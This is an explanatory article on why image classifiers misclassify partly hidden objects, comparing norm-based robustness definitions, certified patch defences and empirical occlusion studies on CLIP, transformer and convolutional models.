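# Occlusion and image classifiers: why partly hidden objects are misclassified and why norm-based robustness methods miss it

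## Occlusion, pixel norms and what it means for a classifier to be robust

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list. An occlusion is something that hides part of the picture, such as a sticker on a road sign, a lamp post in front of a parked car, or a pair of glasses on a face. It replaces the pixels in one region and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers have studied the robustness of classifiers for more than a decade, but mostly against disturbances that may change every pixel a little, whereas an occlusion changes a few pixels a lot. Many standard robustness methods handle occlusion badly, partly because of how they measure a change to an image.

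In research released in February 2020, technicians at the security firm McAfee stuck two inches of black electrical tape across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph speed limit sign. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported that a Tesla then read the limit as 85 and its cruise control sped up. The McAfee researchers told Gizmodo that many people who saw the sign didn't realise it had been altered. The cars were 2016 models with a Mobileye camera system that newer Teslas do not use, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. A test on one sign can't establish a failure rate. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a large-scale test on commercial systems, found that some published attacks worked every time against certain functions, but that overall success was much lower than academic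 results had suggested.

### What a classifier computes, and what "robust" means

The input to the classifier is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour image has three values per pixel. The network turns this list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. In an invented example, the clean sign scores 6.0 for "35", 4.5 for "85" and less for everything else. Tape on the sign changes some of the input numbers, and the change passes through the layers to the scores. If "85" now scores 5.1 and "35" scores 5.0, the label changes to "85". The network has no output for "part of this sign is hidden" unless its designers add one.

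Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, a paper on a tool for checking classifiers against occlusions, give the usual definition of robustness. Take an image x₀ and a set Ω of perturbed versions of it. The classifier is *locally robust* with respect to x₀ and Ω if

label(x) = label(x₀) for every x in Ω.

The word "local" is there because the statement concerns one image. It carries no information about the next photograph of the same sign.

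Whether a classifier is robust therefore depends on Ω. Every classifier is robust if Ω contains only x₀, and if Ω contains every possible image, only a classifier that gives them all the same label is robust. So "this network is robust" is meaningless unless Ω is specified. Robustness over a set carries over to any subset, but not to images outside the set, so a proof of robustness to faint noise is no evidence of robustness to tape if the taped sign isn't in Ω.

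The definition also requires only that the labels match, not that they are correct, so a classifier that reads the 35 sign as 85 both with and without tape is locally robust at that image. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) also requires the original label to be correct.

### Four ways to measure a change

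Most of the literature chooses Ω by distance. It fixes a radius ε and admits every image whose difference from x₀ is at most ε in some *norm*, a rule for boiling the difference down to one number. Four rules matter here:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, i.e. ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

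(Strictly, L0 isn't a norm, since doubling a change doesn't double the count. Everyone calls it one anyway.)

Take an image of three pixels, x₀ = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), and change it in three ways:

| Change | New image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on every pixel | (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Black tape over the first pixel | (0, 0.5, 0.2) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
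| Black tape over the first two pixels | (0, 0, 0.2) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.03 | 0.9 |

An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around x₀ contains the noisy image but neither of the taped images. Widening the radius to 0.9 includes the taped images, but it also lets every pixel change by up to 0.9, which in this example is enough for each pixel to take any value from 0 to 1. The ball then contains every possible three-pixel image, so no classifier that uses at least two labels is robust over it. The L2 ball of radius 1.03 is less extreme, but it still contains the image (0.4, 1.0, 0.7), in which all three pixels have changed by 0.5.

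L0 suits tape better because it counts changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. But it doesn't account for where those pixels are, so fifty pixels in a strip count the same as fifty specks scattered all over the sign. Checking a network against every choice of a few pixels is also a hard combinatorial problem, and *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a search method built only for that.

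An occlusion has a definite size in each norm, as the table shows, so Guo and colleagues' claim that changes such as occlusions are beyond the range of Lp norms is too strong if taken literally. The problem is that a ball large enough to include an occluded image also includes all the other images within that distance. Nakagawa and colleagues add a physical objection. To perturb the entire image, an attacker would have to alter everything in the camera's field of view or break into the system itself, whereas a sticker requires neither.

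### Attacks, defences and proofs

An attack is a search through Ω for an image that the classifier labels wrongly. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust over Ω, but a failed search is very weak evidence that it is. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who tries a million evenly spaced rotations between 0° and 90°. The classifier may be correct at 30° and at 30.00009° but still misclassify the image at some angle in between.

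An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks tried on it so far, but a new attack can quickly break it. Earlier defences against hostile stickers, or patches, cleaned up the image before classification. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) easily broke most of these defences with simple attacks that used full knowledge of the system, so they proposed the first certified defence for patches.

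A certified defence comes with a proof that covers all of Ω, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Such defences are usually judged by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and provably keeps getting right under every allowed change. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes one such defence and reports a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The system labels at least that share correctly however the attacker designs and places the patch, provided the patch stays within the stated limits. Some of the remaining images are misclassified even without a patch, an attacker could change the label of others, and others may be safe even though the proof fails for them.

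A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a trained classifier is locally robust. It is *sound* if its proofs are never wrong, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches the correct answer. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that returned "don't know" for every image would be sound. Complete verifiers typically translate the network into a system of constraints and use a solver to search for an image that changes the label. They give exact answers, but Nakagawa and colleagues judge that they generally require too much computation to be practical.

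A common approach is to give up completeness but keep soundness by replacing Ω with a larger set that is easier to handle. If the label holds over the larger set, it holds over Ω. If it fails there, the misclassified image may lie outside Ω, so the result is inconclusive. How often that happens depends on how much larger the new set is. Nakagawa and colleagues, for example, divide the image into non-overlapping groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups, each by at most ε in L2 norm. The L2 norms of the group changes therefore add up to at most kε. Their "Group-Lasso" set consists of all images that meet this one condition, so the solver no longer has to try different choices of groups.

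A plain L2 ball of radius kε over the whole image also contains every allowed attack, and existing tools could use it directly, but it is looser. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over m groups, the condition on the sum allows kε/m for each group, while the L2 ball allows kε/√m, which is ten times as much for a hundred groups. With the tighter set, Nakagawa and colleagues verified 91% of the samples on a digit classifier with adversarial training (training on images perturbed to raise its error), while earlier methods verified at most 70%. These percentages apply to patches whose strength is limited to ε, and a real sticker may exceed that limit.

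### What counts as an occlusion

*CertMask* (2025), another defence against patches, contains a compact formula for an occluded image:

x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x.

Here x is the original image, z is the content of the patch, and the mask r is 1 on the covered pixels and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. So x′ equals z on the covered pixels and x everywhere else. In the last row of the table above, r is (1, 1, 0) and z is black.

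Guo and colleagues describe an occlusion by its position, size, shape and colouring. Size is the number of covered pixels, and the shape can be square, triangular or irregular. If the occlusion doesn't line up with the pixel grid, each pixel at its edge takes a blend of the old and new values. Fixing some of these properties and letting the rest vary gives a set Ω. *CertMask* assumes that the defender knows the dimensions of a rectangular patch, while the attacker chooses its location and content.

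The colouring is what separates the main cases:

| Kind | What fills the region | Limit on the covered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental cover | Whatever happens to be in the way | None, but nobody chose it to cause an error |
| Uniform occlusion | One colour throughout | All covered pixels share one value |
| Multiform occlusion | A separate change for each pixel | At most ε away from the original value |
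| Adversarial patch | A pattern chosen to cause an error | None |

Guo and colleagues show a 70 km/h traffic sign that a network labels "30" after a 5×5 multiform occlusion, and another sign that it labels "30" after a uniform occlusion of only 3×3 pixels.

For accidental cover, the natural measure is the average drop in accuracy, since a leaf's position isn't chosen to cause errors. The other three call for a worst-case test, where a proof for one set of occlusions also covers any set it contains. A proof that a classifier withstands every adversarial patch of a given size therefore covers plain black tape and fallen leaves that fit inside the region. But a classifier can withstand a black square in every position and still misclassify a sign covered by a printed pattern of the same size. Guo and colleagues call uniform occlusion a special case of multiform occlusion, which is true only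 when ε is large enough. Blackening a white pixel changes it by 1, so a proof for multiform occlusions with ε = 0.1 doesn't cover black tape on a white sign.

Papers use different names for the same kinds of occlusion, so the limit on the covered pixels is a better guide to what a paper means than the word it uses. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) uses "occlusion" for a black square and "patch" for the multiform kind, with its limit ε. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), the attacker has free control of everything inside the patch. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) uses "non-uniform occlusion", and bounds the covered pixels by ε in one place but allows any value from 0 to 255 in another.

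### The trouble with "semantic"

Many papers divide image changes into semantic and non-semantic ones and count occlusion, rotation and brightness changes as semantic, but they don't agree on what "semantic" means.

Guo and colleagues call a change to an image semantic if a person can make sense of it (somebody stuck tape on the sign, or the camera tilted), and non-semantic if it is noise with no particular meaning.

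Mohapatra and colleagues classify perturbations by their mathematical form. They write the perturbed image as g(x, ε₁, …, εₖ), where each εᵢ is a parameter such as a rotation angle or a shift, and they measure the size of the change on these k numbers instead of on the pixels. Rotation needs one number, brightness with contrast needs two, and a square occlusion needs three (two coordinates for its corner and one for its size). They note that ordinary pixel-by-pixel noise fits the same formula, with k equal to the number of pixels. The formula therefore excludes nothing without the added requirement that the parameters be few and interpretable, and Mohapatra and colleagues set no upper limit on k.

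Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen contrast changes inside a small norm ball, which an observer can't perceive, with perceivable changes to some feature that leave the image's meaning intact. On this reading, a black square in the corner of a speed limit sign is a change of the second kind. Moving the square over the digits changes only its two position coordinates, but it no longer preserves the meaning, because nobody could then tell what the limit is.

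The first two criteria work best together, defining a semantic perturbation as a change that a few human-interpretable parameters can describe. A black square meets this definition easily, but an adversarial patch meets it only partly. The patch's position and size are interpretable, but its content is a block of pixel values that an optimiser chose to mislead the network, which is very close to what Guo and colleagues mean by noise. They nevertheless count the patches of Chiang and colleagues as occlusions, and so as semantic. An adversarial patch fits the third criterion better, because a small patch is visible and leaves the sign readable. However, the "patch" on Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's own list of semantic perturbations has the limit ε, and nobody would see it if ε were small enough.

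Whether robustness to occlusion can be checked by testing every case depends on what may fill the hidden square. In a greyscale image of 32×32 pixels, a 5×5 square has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions. If the square is always black, a computer can run the classifier on all 784 images, and no further proof is needed. If an attacker can choose the brightness of each pixel in the square, there are 25 more parameters. With 256 brightness levels, that makes roughly 10⁶⁰ patterns for each position, which is too many to test.

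The split vocabulary may also have kept related lines of research separate. In 2026, three years after Guo and colleagues published a verifier for occlusions, Nakagawa and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had dealt with verification methods specialised for patch attacks.

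## Partly hidden vehicles and everyday objects: how much accuracy is lost, and why

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) measured how much accidental cover lowers average accuracy in classifying military vehicles (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*). They covered increasing amounts of photographs of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks, and recorded how often nine CLIP models still gave the right label.

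A CLIP model converts images and phrases into lists of numbers. Training on captioned web images brings the lists for matching images and phrases close together. To classify a photograph, a program compares the photograph's list with the list for each class name and returns the name whose list is closest. This *zero-shot* classification requires no labelled photographs of the classes, which makes it attractive for defence work, where such photographs are scarce.

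The team kept about 30 photographs per class for testing and painted mid-grey over them in five patterns, from 0% to 100% of the pixels in steps of 5%:

- Slide: a vertical edge moves from left to right and hides everything behind it, as a building would.
- Bars: six evenly spaced vertical bars grow wider.
- Grid: randomly chosen cells of a 10×10 grid turn grey.
- Rain: streaks fall within 5° of the vertical.
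- Snow: small discs, one to three pixels across, land all over the picture.

Each combination of model and pattern gives a curve of 21 accuracies. To compare the curves, the researchers reduce each one to a *normalised area under the curve*, or NAUC. With A₀ for the accuracy on uncovered images and Aᵢ for the accuracy at level i,

NAUC = (1/A₀) × (1/20) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2, for i from 0 to 19.

The formula printed in the paper has an off-by-one error in its indices. The sum gives the average height of the curve, and dividing by A₀ expresses it as a share of the clean accuracy. If accuracy fell in a straight line from A₀ to zero, the NAUC would be 50%. No useful classifier can reach 100%, because when the pictures are fully covered they are all the same grey rectangle, and a guess is right about one time in 18.

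### Scattered specks do more damage than solid shapes

One of the better models, a Perception Encoder (PE-Core) with 320 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), labelled 81.0% of the uncovered photographs correctly. Its NAUC was 81.1% for bars, 78.8% for the slide, 76.7% for the grid, 62.2% for rain and 60.4% for snow. With the same number of pixels greyed out, about 80% of the picture, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points under bars, to roughly 59%, and by 60.2 points under rain, to roughly 21%.

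The abstract sums this up as 61.3% for dispersed cover against 78.9% for contiguous cover. It lists the grid as dispersed, but the 78.9% figure includes it with contiguous cover. Moving the grid to the dispersed group gives 66.4% against 80.0%, so the conclusion still holds. An older CLIP transformer was an exception, keeping slightly more of its accuracy under snow (60.0%) than under bars (54.5%).

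The next table shows the effect of size and training. CLIPA is a family of CLIP models trained with a method that uses less compute. The last column is clean accuracy times average NAUC, which equals the plain average accuracy over all patterns and levels of cover.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Average NAUC | Average accuracy under cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA-L | 304 million | 55.6% | 65.1% | 36% |
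| CLIPA-H | 632 million | 65.2% | 69.2% | 45% |
| CLIPA-G | 1.85 billion | 68.5% | 72.0% | 49% |
| PE-Core-B | 90 million | 70.5% | 56.0% | 39% |
| PE-Core-L | 320 million | 81.0% | 71.8% | 58% |
| PE-Core-G | 1.88 billion | 88.5% | 76.6% | 68% |
| CLIPA-L, new final layer | 304 million | 84.0% | 57.7% | 48% |
| CLIPA-L, fully retrained | 304 million | 93.3% | 62.9% | 59% |

Within each family, larger models keep more of their accuracy. PE-Core-L beats CLIPA-L, which is about the same size, by 6.7 points of NAUC. The researchers credit better training data and stronger *augmentation* (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and altered colours). They write that the two models take the same input size, but according to the model names in their table, PE-Core-L takes 336×336 pixels and CLIPA-L takes 224×224. Resolution may therefore explain part of the gap.

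NAUC is easy to misread, since a model with poor clean accuracy has less to lose. PE-Core-B has a lower NAUC than CLIPA-L but labels more covered pictures correctly. The same problem affects the paper's finding that training on vehicle photographs trades robustness for accuracy. A new final layer cut the NAUC for snow from 54.0% to 36.0%, and full retraining cut it to 44.5%. Averaged over all amounts of snow, however, plain accuracy was about 30% for the original model, 30% with the new final layer and 42% after full retraining. There is a real loss at some levels: at 30% snow the model with the new final layer scored 43.1%, below the original's 49.1%. The fully retrained model was at least level with the original throughout. (The abstract gives the new-layer model 88.0% clean accuracy, the results table 84.0%.)

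All of this rests on one run per test and roughly 540 photographs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Real cover, with people for comparison

Grey shapes are easy to control but don't look like real obstacles. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, cropped about 88,000 pictures from videos in which objects block one another. The pictures cover 23 classes, such as parrot, tiger and person, and fall into three groups by how much of the object is hidden.

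The team tested two main kinds of model. A *convolutional network* passes small filters over the image and combines neighbouring values layer by layer. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into small square patches and relates them to one another directly. The team also tested CompositionalNet, which recognises objects by their parts and is designed to handle occlusion. They fine-tuned every model (continued its training) only on pictures of uncovered objects.

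| Model | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet (part-based) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% |
| Swin with Mixup (transformer) | 89.4% | 76.0% | 59.7% |

Some errors are unavoidable if a suitcase hides all of a cat except its tail, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show a fault in the model. Kassaw and colleagues therefore asked 20 people to label 200 pictures each, drawn from a set of 552, and used their accuracy to estimate how well any observer could do. Without the two lowest scorers, people got 94.7% right with nothing hidden, 86.2% with up to half hidden and 80.0% with more than half hidden. Swin with Mixup, the best model, scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2% on the same pictures.

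People lost 14.7 points between the easiest and hardest groups, and Swin lost 16.8. If people come close to the best possible performance, most of Swin's loss comes from missing information that no model could recover. That is a surprisingly good result for Swin, but there are reasons for caution. Each group has only 184 pictures, so a gap of 2.8 points is about five pictures. The team filtered out small and blurred images, with thresholds set so that top models scored about 90% when nothing was hidden. The three groups also contain different pictures, which may differ in more than how much of the object is hidden.

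An earlier study suggested that people were far better than convolutional networks at recognizing mostly hidden vehicles. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019), Zhu, Tang and colleagues pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over each of 500 vehicles, usually hiding 60–80% of the vehicle. People named 93.3% of the vehicles correctly. Three convolutional networks got 50.0–62.6% right, down from 89.8–94.7% on the uncovered pictures.

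The human figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy. Participants typed free answers without knowing there were only five classes, and the researchers dropped 5,359 answers that matched none of the classes or more than one. Counting all of those as wrong would lower human accuracy to about 73%, still above every network. Much of the improvement since 2019 comes from newer models. VGG16, the best of the three networks that year, scored 55.4% on the heavily covered pictures in Kassaw and colleagues' comparison with people. That was almost 25 points below the human score, although VGG16 was already 19 points behind with nothing hidden.

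Other recent work looks at models that do more than assign a label. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tests robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The success rates of most existing models drop sharply as the cover over the target object goes from light to heavy, though a failed grasp can result from bad planning as well as bad recognition. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) created 1,365 images to question multimodal language models about occlusion, which tests reasoning about a scene more than classification.

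### Lost evidence and false evidence

An obstacle removes detail from an image and adds edges, colours and textures of its own, which the network processes along with those of the object. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) treats these as separate causes of error. One can separate their effects by keeping the obstacle's shape and position fixed and changing only its appearance. The same pixels of the object stay hidden, so any difference in accuracy comes from that change.

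One experiment used Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car. Irregular blobs made by a noise generator covered parts of the cars, filled with plain grey or with cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. Foliage and rubble reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on uncovered cars far more than grey did. Smoke, which has little texture, was less harmful than foliage or rubble. In heat maps, the network's attention stayed on the visible parts of the car when the cover was grey, but often shifted to the cover when it was foliage or rubble, which may explain the difference.

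The appendix of Kassaw and colleagues has figures for a similar comparison. They placed boxes of various kinds at random positions over the uncovered pictures, and these are the accuracies with more than half of the object hidden:

| Cover | ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | DeiT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 86.2% | 89.1% |
| Black box | 57.4% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
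| Random noise | 51.4% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Zebra print | 26.7% | 35.9% | 76.2% |
| Pasted objects | 51.0% | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| Real cover (other pictures) | 49.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |

Partly covering objects with a black box lowered DeiT's accuracy by 11 points, while zebra print lowered it by 50. Most of the drop from zebra print must therefore come from the false evidence it adds. The choice of texture matters a lot because "zebra" is one of the 23 classes, and DeiT may have labeled the covered objects as zebras. Hostile stickers and printed eyeglass frames, discussed in later sections, are designed to exploit the same weakness. Swin's accuracy barely fell, and the experiment doesn't show why.

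Kassaw and colleagues found with a statistical test that models rank in a similar order under different kinds of cover, and rightly conclude that artificial cover is a reasonable substitute for real cover when comparing models. But a model's accuracy can differ greatly between the two. Swin scored 78.5% on objects behind black boxes and 59.4% on objects behind real obstacles, so anyone who used the first figure to predict its accuracy in the field would overestimate it by about 19 percentage points.

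#### Black is not neutral

Even a plain black square adds false evidence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with 16×16-pixel patches blacked out. As they blacked out more patches, the model increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Black squares scattered over a photograph do look somewhat like a crossword. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions were unrelated to the original object. Labels changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important regions first.

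This helps explain an extreme result in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which tested classifiers on ImageNet pictures with half of the patches set to black. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50, still labelled 70% of the pictures correctly, so the visible half clearly contained enough information to classify most of them. ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

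An experiment in the paper's appendix shows that a classifier can fail even when the whole object is visible. The researchers shrank each picture to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 square. DeiT-S scored 62.9% on these images, while ResNet-50 scored 5.4%.

#### When the deciding region disappears

Measuring the effect of lost evidence alone requires removing part of the image without putting anything in its place. A convolutional network can't accept an image with a hole in it, but a transformer processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some missing. Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a small transformer's input. The transformer kept its original label for most pictures even with large parts missing, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old.

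LIME scores each region of an image by its influence on the label. Removing the highest-scoring regions first changed the transformer's label much sooner than removing random regions. The order made hardly any difference for the ResNet-50, because the black squares did about the same damage wherever they fell. Losing a deciding region therefore does cause errors, but the effect is hard to see in a network that black squares easily mislead.

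How much a hidden region matters also depends on the classes. A dog is still recognisable as a dog when its legs are hidden, but two car models may differ only in their headlights, and then they can't be told apart when the headlights are hidden.

### Whether the architecture contains the damage

The figures from Naseer and colleagues suggest that transformers handle occlusion far better. Some of that advantage might come from the choice of mask, because the black squares lined up exactly with the transformers' patches. To check this, the researchers shifted the masks, changed the size of the squares and blacked out single pixels. The transformers stayed ahead, though the gap shrank considerably with very large squares.

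Training is harder to rule out. DeiT's training used heavy augmentation, and the results of Kassaw and colleagues suggest that this matters a great deal. DeiT has the same basic design as the original vision transformer, ViT, but with black boxes over up to half of the object, DeiT's accuracy stayed at 86.2% while ViT's fell from 80.0% to 36.7%. (ViT may also have been badly tuned, since it did much better when real obstacles hid the object, at 65.9%.) Jain and colleagues gave both of their networks the same basic augmentation, but they hid parts of the image with black squares for one and by dropping patches for the other, so their comparison doesn't isolate the architecture either.

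The fairest comparison is probably van Woerden and colleagues' test of two models from the original CLIP release. One is convolutional and the other is a transformer, but they have similar numbers of parameters and both scored 34.8% on the uncovered vehicles.

| Pattern | Convolutional (NAUC) | Transformer (NAUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 38.2% | 60.0% |
| Rain | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Grid | 48.9% | 64.5% |
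| Bars | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Slide | 72.2% | 74.8% |

The transformer leads by about 22 points for snow and rain and by under 3 points for the slide. The researchers attribute this to the early layers of a convolutional network, which combine only neighbouring pixels, so specks all over the picture corrupt nearly every local result before the network combines information from the whole image. A transformer relates distant patches from the first layer onward and can give less weight to the damaged ones.

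That protection has a limit, which the size of the patches may explain. If an image is divided into a 14×14 grid of patches, a solid cover that hides a quarter of the image and lines up with the patches removes 49 of them and leaves 147 untouched. If the hidden pixels are instead scattered individually at random, practically every patch loses about a quarter of its pixels, so almost none stay intact.

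Kassaw and colleagues drew grey lines and grids over objects, as a fence would, and compared Swin with people. Swin did about as well as people when solid boxes hid much of the object, but about nine points worse when thin lines did. In a second experiment, squares of four pixels or less, no larger than Swin's typical 4×4-pixel patches, hurt Swin more relative to people than squares of eight pixels or more. Each experiment tested only five people on 50 pictures each, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

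Architecture matters less with real obstacles than the black-square tests suggest. From no occlusion to heavy occlusion, ResNet-50 lost 32.5 percentage points of accuracy and Swin with Mixup lost 29.7. Kassaw and colleagues infer that no model they tested has a special advantage under occlusion, and that a model that does better on unoccluded images will also do better on occluded ones. This is roughly right when the loss is measured in points, but Swin kept 67% of its unoccluded accuracy, compared with 59% for ResNet-50.

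Models designed for occlusion have a mixed record. Zhu and colleagues built one that detects parts, such as wheels and licence plates, then checks whether their positions fit a known object. It scored 67.0% under extreme occlusion, against 62.6% for the best ordinary network. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also presents part-based models as inherently robust to partial occlusion. But CompositionalNet came last in the test on real obstacles, and Kassaw and colleagues suspect that its earlier success depended on simpler data with few classes.

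### Training with random cover

If networks fail because their training pictures rarely show covered objects, the obvious remedy is to cover parts of some objects during training. *Cutout*, which DeVries and Taylor introduced in 2017, places a grey box over part of each training image and leaves the label unchanged. The network then can't depend on one telling detail, since the box may hide it. Related methods combine two pictures and mix their labels in proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into the other, while Mixup averages the two pixel by pixel.

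Jain and colleagues tested the principle most directly, although with many small squares instead of Cutout's single box. They retrained the ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predicted labels then changed far less often as patches were removed. Much of the original model's difficulty with black squares therefore came from not having seen them in training. *TransMix* (2021), a variant of CutMix for transformers, similarly reports that DeiT-S became more accurate at every level of blanked patches, most clearly when over 70% were blanked.

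Both tests use blank squares, and the benefit shrinks with other kinds of cover. Kassaw and colleagues found that CutMix raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy on objects behind heavy zebra print from 26.7% to 48.4%, but lowered it from 49.6% to 48.0% on objects behind heavy real cover. Swin's accuracy on real cover rose 0.3 points with Mixup and fell 1.3 points with CutMix.

Zhu and colleagues had earlier tried a different remedy for the same problem, adding a memory network meant to restore the features of the uncovered object. It raised accuracy on objects behind plain masks from 40.9% to 46.8%, but lowered accuracy on objects behind pasted objects from 48.6% to 46.0%. Their explanation is that a plain mask mostly turns off parts of the network, while a real object also activates features that belong to something else. They also doubted that training on covered pictures could solve the problem,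 because there are far too many ways to cover an object to include them all in a training set.

#### Finding the cover first

Gijzen and colleagues get around this by making every obstacle look the same. OASIC needs no list of possible obstacles. It handles a photograph in four steps:

1. An existing tool, AnomalyDINO, compares the photograph with uncovered reference pictures, one per class, and gives each pixel a score for how out of place it looks.
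2. A threshold, calculated afresh for each photograph, splits the pixels into covered and visible ones, and the program paints the covered ones grey.
3. The average score over all pixels serves as an estimate of how much of the picture is hidden.
4. The program passes the grey-masked picture to one of 11 classifiers, each fine-tuned with random grey cover up to a different maximum (0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%), choosing the one whose maximum is closest to the estimate.

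Painting over the obstacle removes its false evidence, and training with grey cover prepares the classifiers for the missing evidence. The last step is included because each classifier did best on test pictures with close to the maximum cover it was trained on, and no single classifier was best at every level.

On Stanford Cars, the area under OASIC's accuracy curve was 23.7 points higher than that of a model fine-tuned on uncovered cars, and 18.5 points higher than that of a model fine-tuned on cars behind foliage. Fine-tuning on foliage instead of uncovered cars therefore increased the area by only about 5 points. Masking and model selection each contributed to OASIC's gain.

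The weak spot is the map of covered pixels. Its score is the chance that a covered pixel looks more out of place than a visible one, so 50% is no better than guessing. With 20% of the picture hidden, the map scored 94–96% for all three materials. With 80% hidden, it scored 76% for smoke, 67% for foliage and 58% for rubble. The program can therefore hardly tell rubble from car when most of the picture is rubble, which is when it needs the map most. For foliage at that level, a rival tool that was given information on what to look for scored higher, at 74%. Every obstacle in the test was a cut-out pasted onto a fully visible car, so the gains have yet to be shown for cars photographed behind real trees.

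## One black square on a handwritten digit, measured in pixel norms

A black square on a handwritten digit is easier to describe exactly than foliage or rubble, so simple arithmetic can show whether a norm ball is a workable substitute for a set of occlusions. The digits are in the format of MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images with white strokes on a black background. Each image has 28×28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the square covers 5×5 of them.

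The size of the change depends on what lies under the square. At worst all 25 pixels are white and drop from 1 to 0. MNIST strokes are usually thinner than five pixels, so a square normally covers some background too, which is already black and doesn't change. These sizes follow directly from the definitions of the norms:

| What the square covers | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 white pixels (worst case) | 25 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
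| A white stroke three pixels wide | 15 | 15 | 3.9 | 1 |
| One white pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Very different changes can have the same L2 size. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.18 also gives a size of about 5, because √784 = 28 and 28 × 0.18 ≈ 5. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) shows a noisy photograph and a patched one that have identical L2 distortion but look very different.

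A norm certificate proves that the label stays the same throughout a ball around the image. To cover every black square, the ball's radius must be at least as large as the worst case in the table. Each norm has a different problem at that radius.

### The grey image in every L∞ ball

As in the earlier three-pixel example, an L∞ ball large enough for the worst case, here with radius 1, contains every possible image.

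Even half that radius is too large. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies in the L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around every image. To be robust at a picture of a 3, the classifier must label the grey image "3", but to be robust at a picture of an 8, it must label the same image "8", so it can't be robust at both.

This argument uses only the definitions of the norm and of local robustness, so it holds for every classifier. At radius 0.5, a sound verifier can certify only images that share the grey image's label. If the ten digits are equally common, certified accuracy can't exceed 10%.

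*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) generalizes this argument. It links images from different classes whose balls share a point, and uses these links to calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack. The calculation also covers classifiers that choose labels at random. When the balls around several images of different classes share a point, the classifier's chances of getting each image right add up to at most 1. For ten digits whose balls all contain the grey image, the average chance is therefore at most 10%, so randomness doesn't help.

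The grey image is also useful for checking published results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends verifying that accuracy falls to that of random guessing when the distortion is large. If a test on MNIST reported 80% accuracy against L∞ attacks of size 0.5, the attack must have been too weak, since replacing every digit with grey would have lowered accuracy further.

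At any radius below 0.5, the L∞ balls around two digits don't overlap if even one pixel is white in one image and black in the other, and almost any two digits have such a pixel. Overlap therefore largely doesn't rule out L∞ robustness on MNIST, where a common radius is 0.3. But a ball of that size around a digit contains no image in which the square has blackened a white pixel.

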